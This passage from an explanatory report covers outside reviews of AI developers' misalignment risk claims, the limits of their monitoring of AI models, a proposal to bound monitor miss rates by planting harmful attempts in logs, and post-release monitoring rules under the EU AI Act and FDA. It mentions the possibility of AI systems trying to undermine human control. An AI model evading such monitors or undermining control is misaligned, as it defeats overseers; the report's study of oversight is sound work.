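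Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, though they described this as their best guess. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, rather than that the safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

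The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

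A safety case that depends on limited capability weakens as models become more capable. METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's claims on automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

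Neither developer appears to base its case on conformal or anytime-valid bounds. Anthropic's eight claims use terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", and none states a numerical limit. 日本時事新聞's detailed account of OpenAI's safeguards gives detection and stopping times but no bound on how often the safeguards fail.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the wider complaint that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A developer could give outsiders a statistical claim to check by planting harmful attempts in its own logs and publishing an upper limit on the share its monitors miss. That limit would apply only to attempts like the planted ones, and it would not measure whether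 a system might try to undermine human control.

Outside access is improving. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. The office assistant would probably not count as high-risk if it only sorted mail, but it would if it ranked job applicants.

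Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a statistical guarantee. Providers must test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but they choose the thresholds to suit the system's purpose. The Act does not require a conformal bound, an anytime-valid test or any particular error rate.

Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Act sets no limit on how long they may take to become aware. A company with a slow monitor could therefore report an incident months after the harm occurred and still meet the deadline.

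Providers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risks under these rules and under California's frontier AI law. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models that only its staff use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices seek advance approval for future changes through a "predetermined change control plan". Its guidance recommends that the maker describe each planned change, explain how it will test the result, set criteria for accepting it and assess the risks. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends plans for monitoring performance after release, and confidence intervals for validation results. Ordinary confidence intervals would not stay valid if a hospital checked the device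 every day and stopped when the results looked bad.

The FDA does not ask for conformal or anytime-valid guarantees either. *Science of Safe AI* notes that medicine lacks good statistical tools for retraining a model on new patient data while keeping evaluation rigorous. It adds that every new patient may differ from those in the training data, which would also undermine a bound calibrated on earlier patients.
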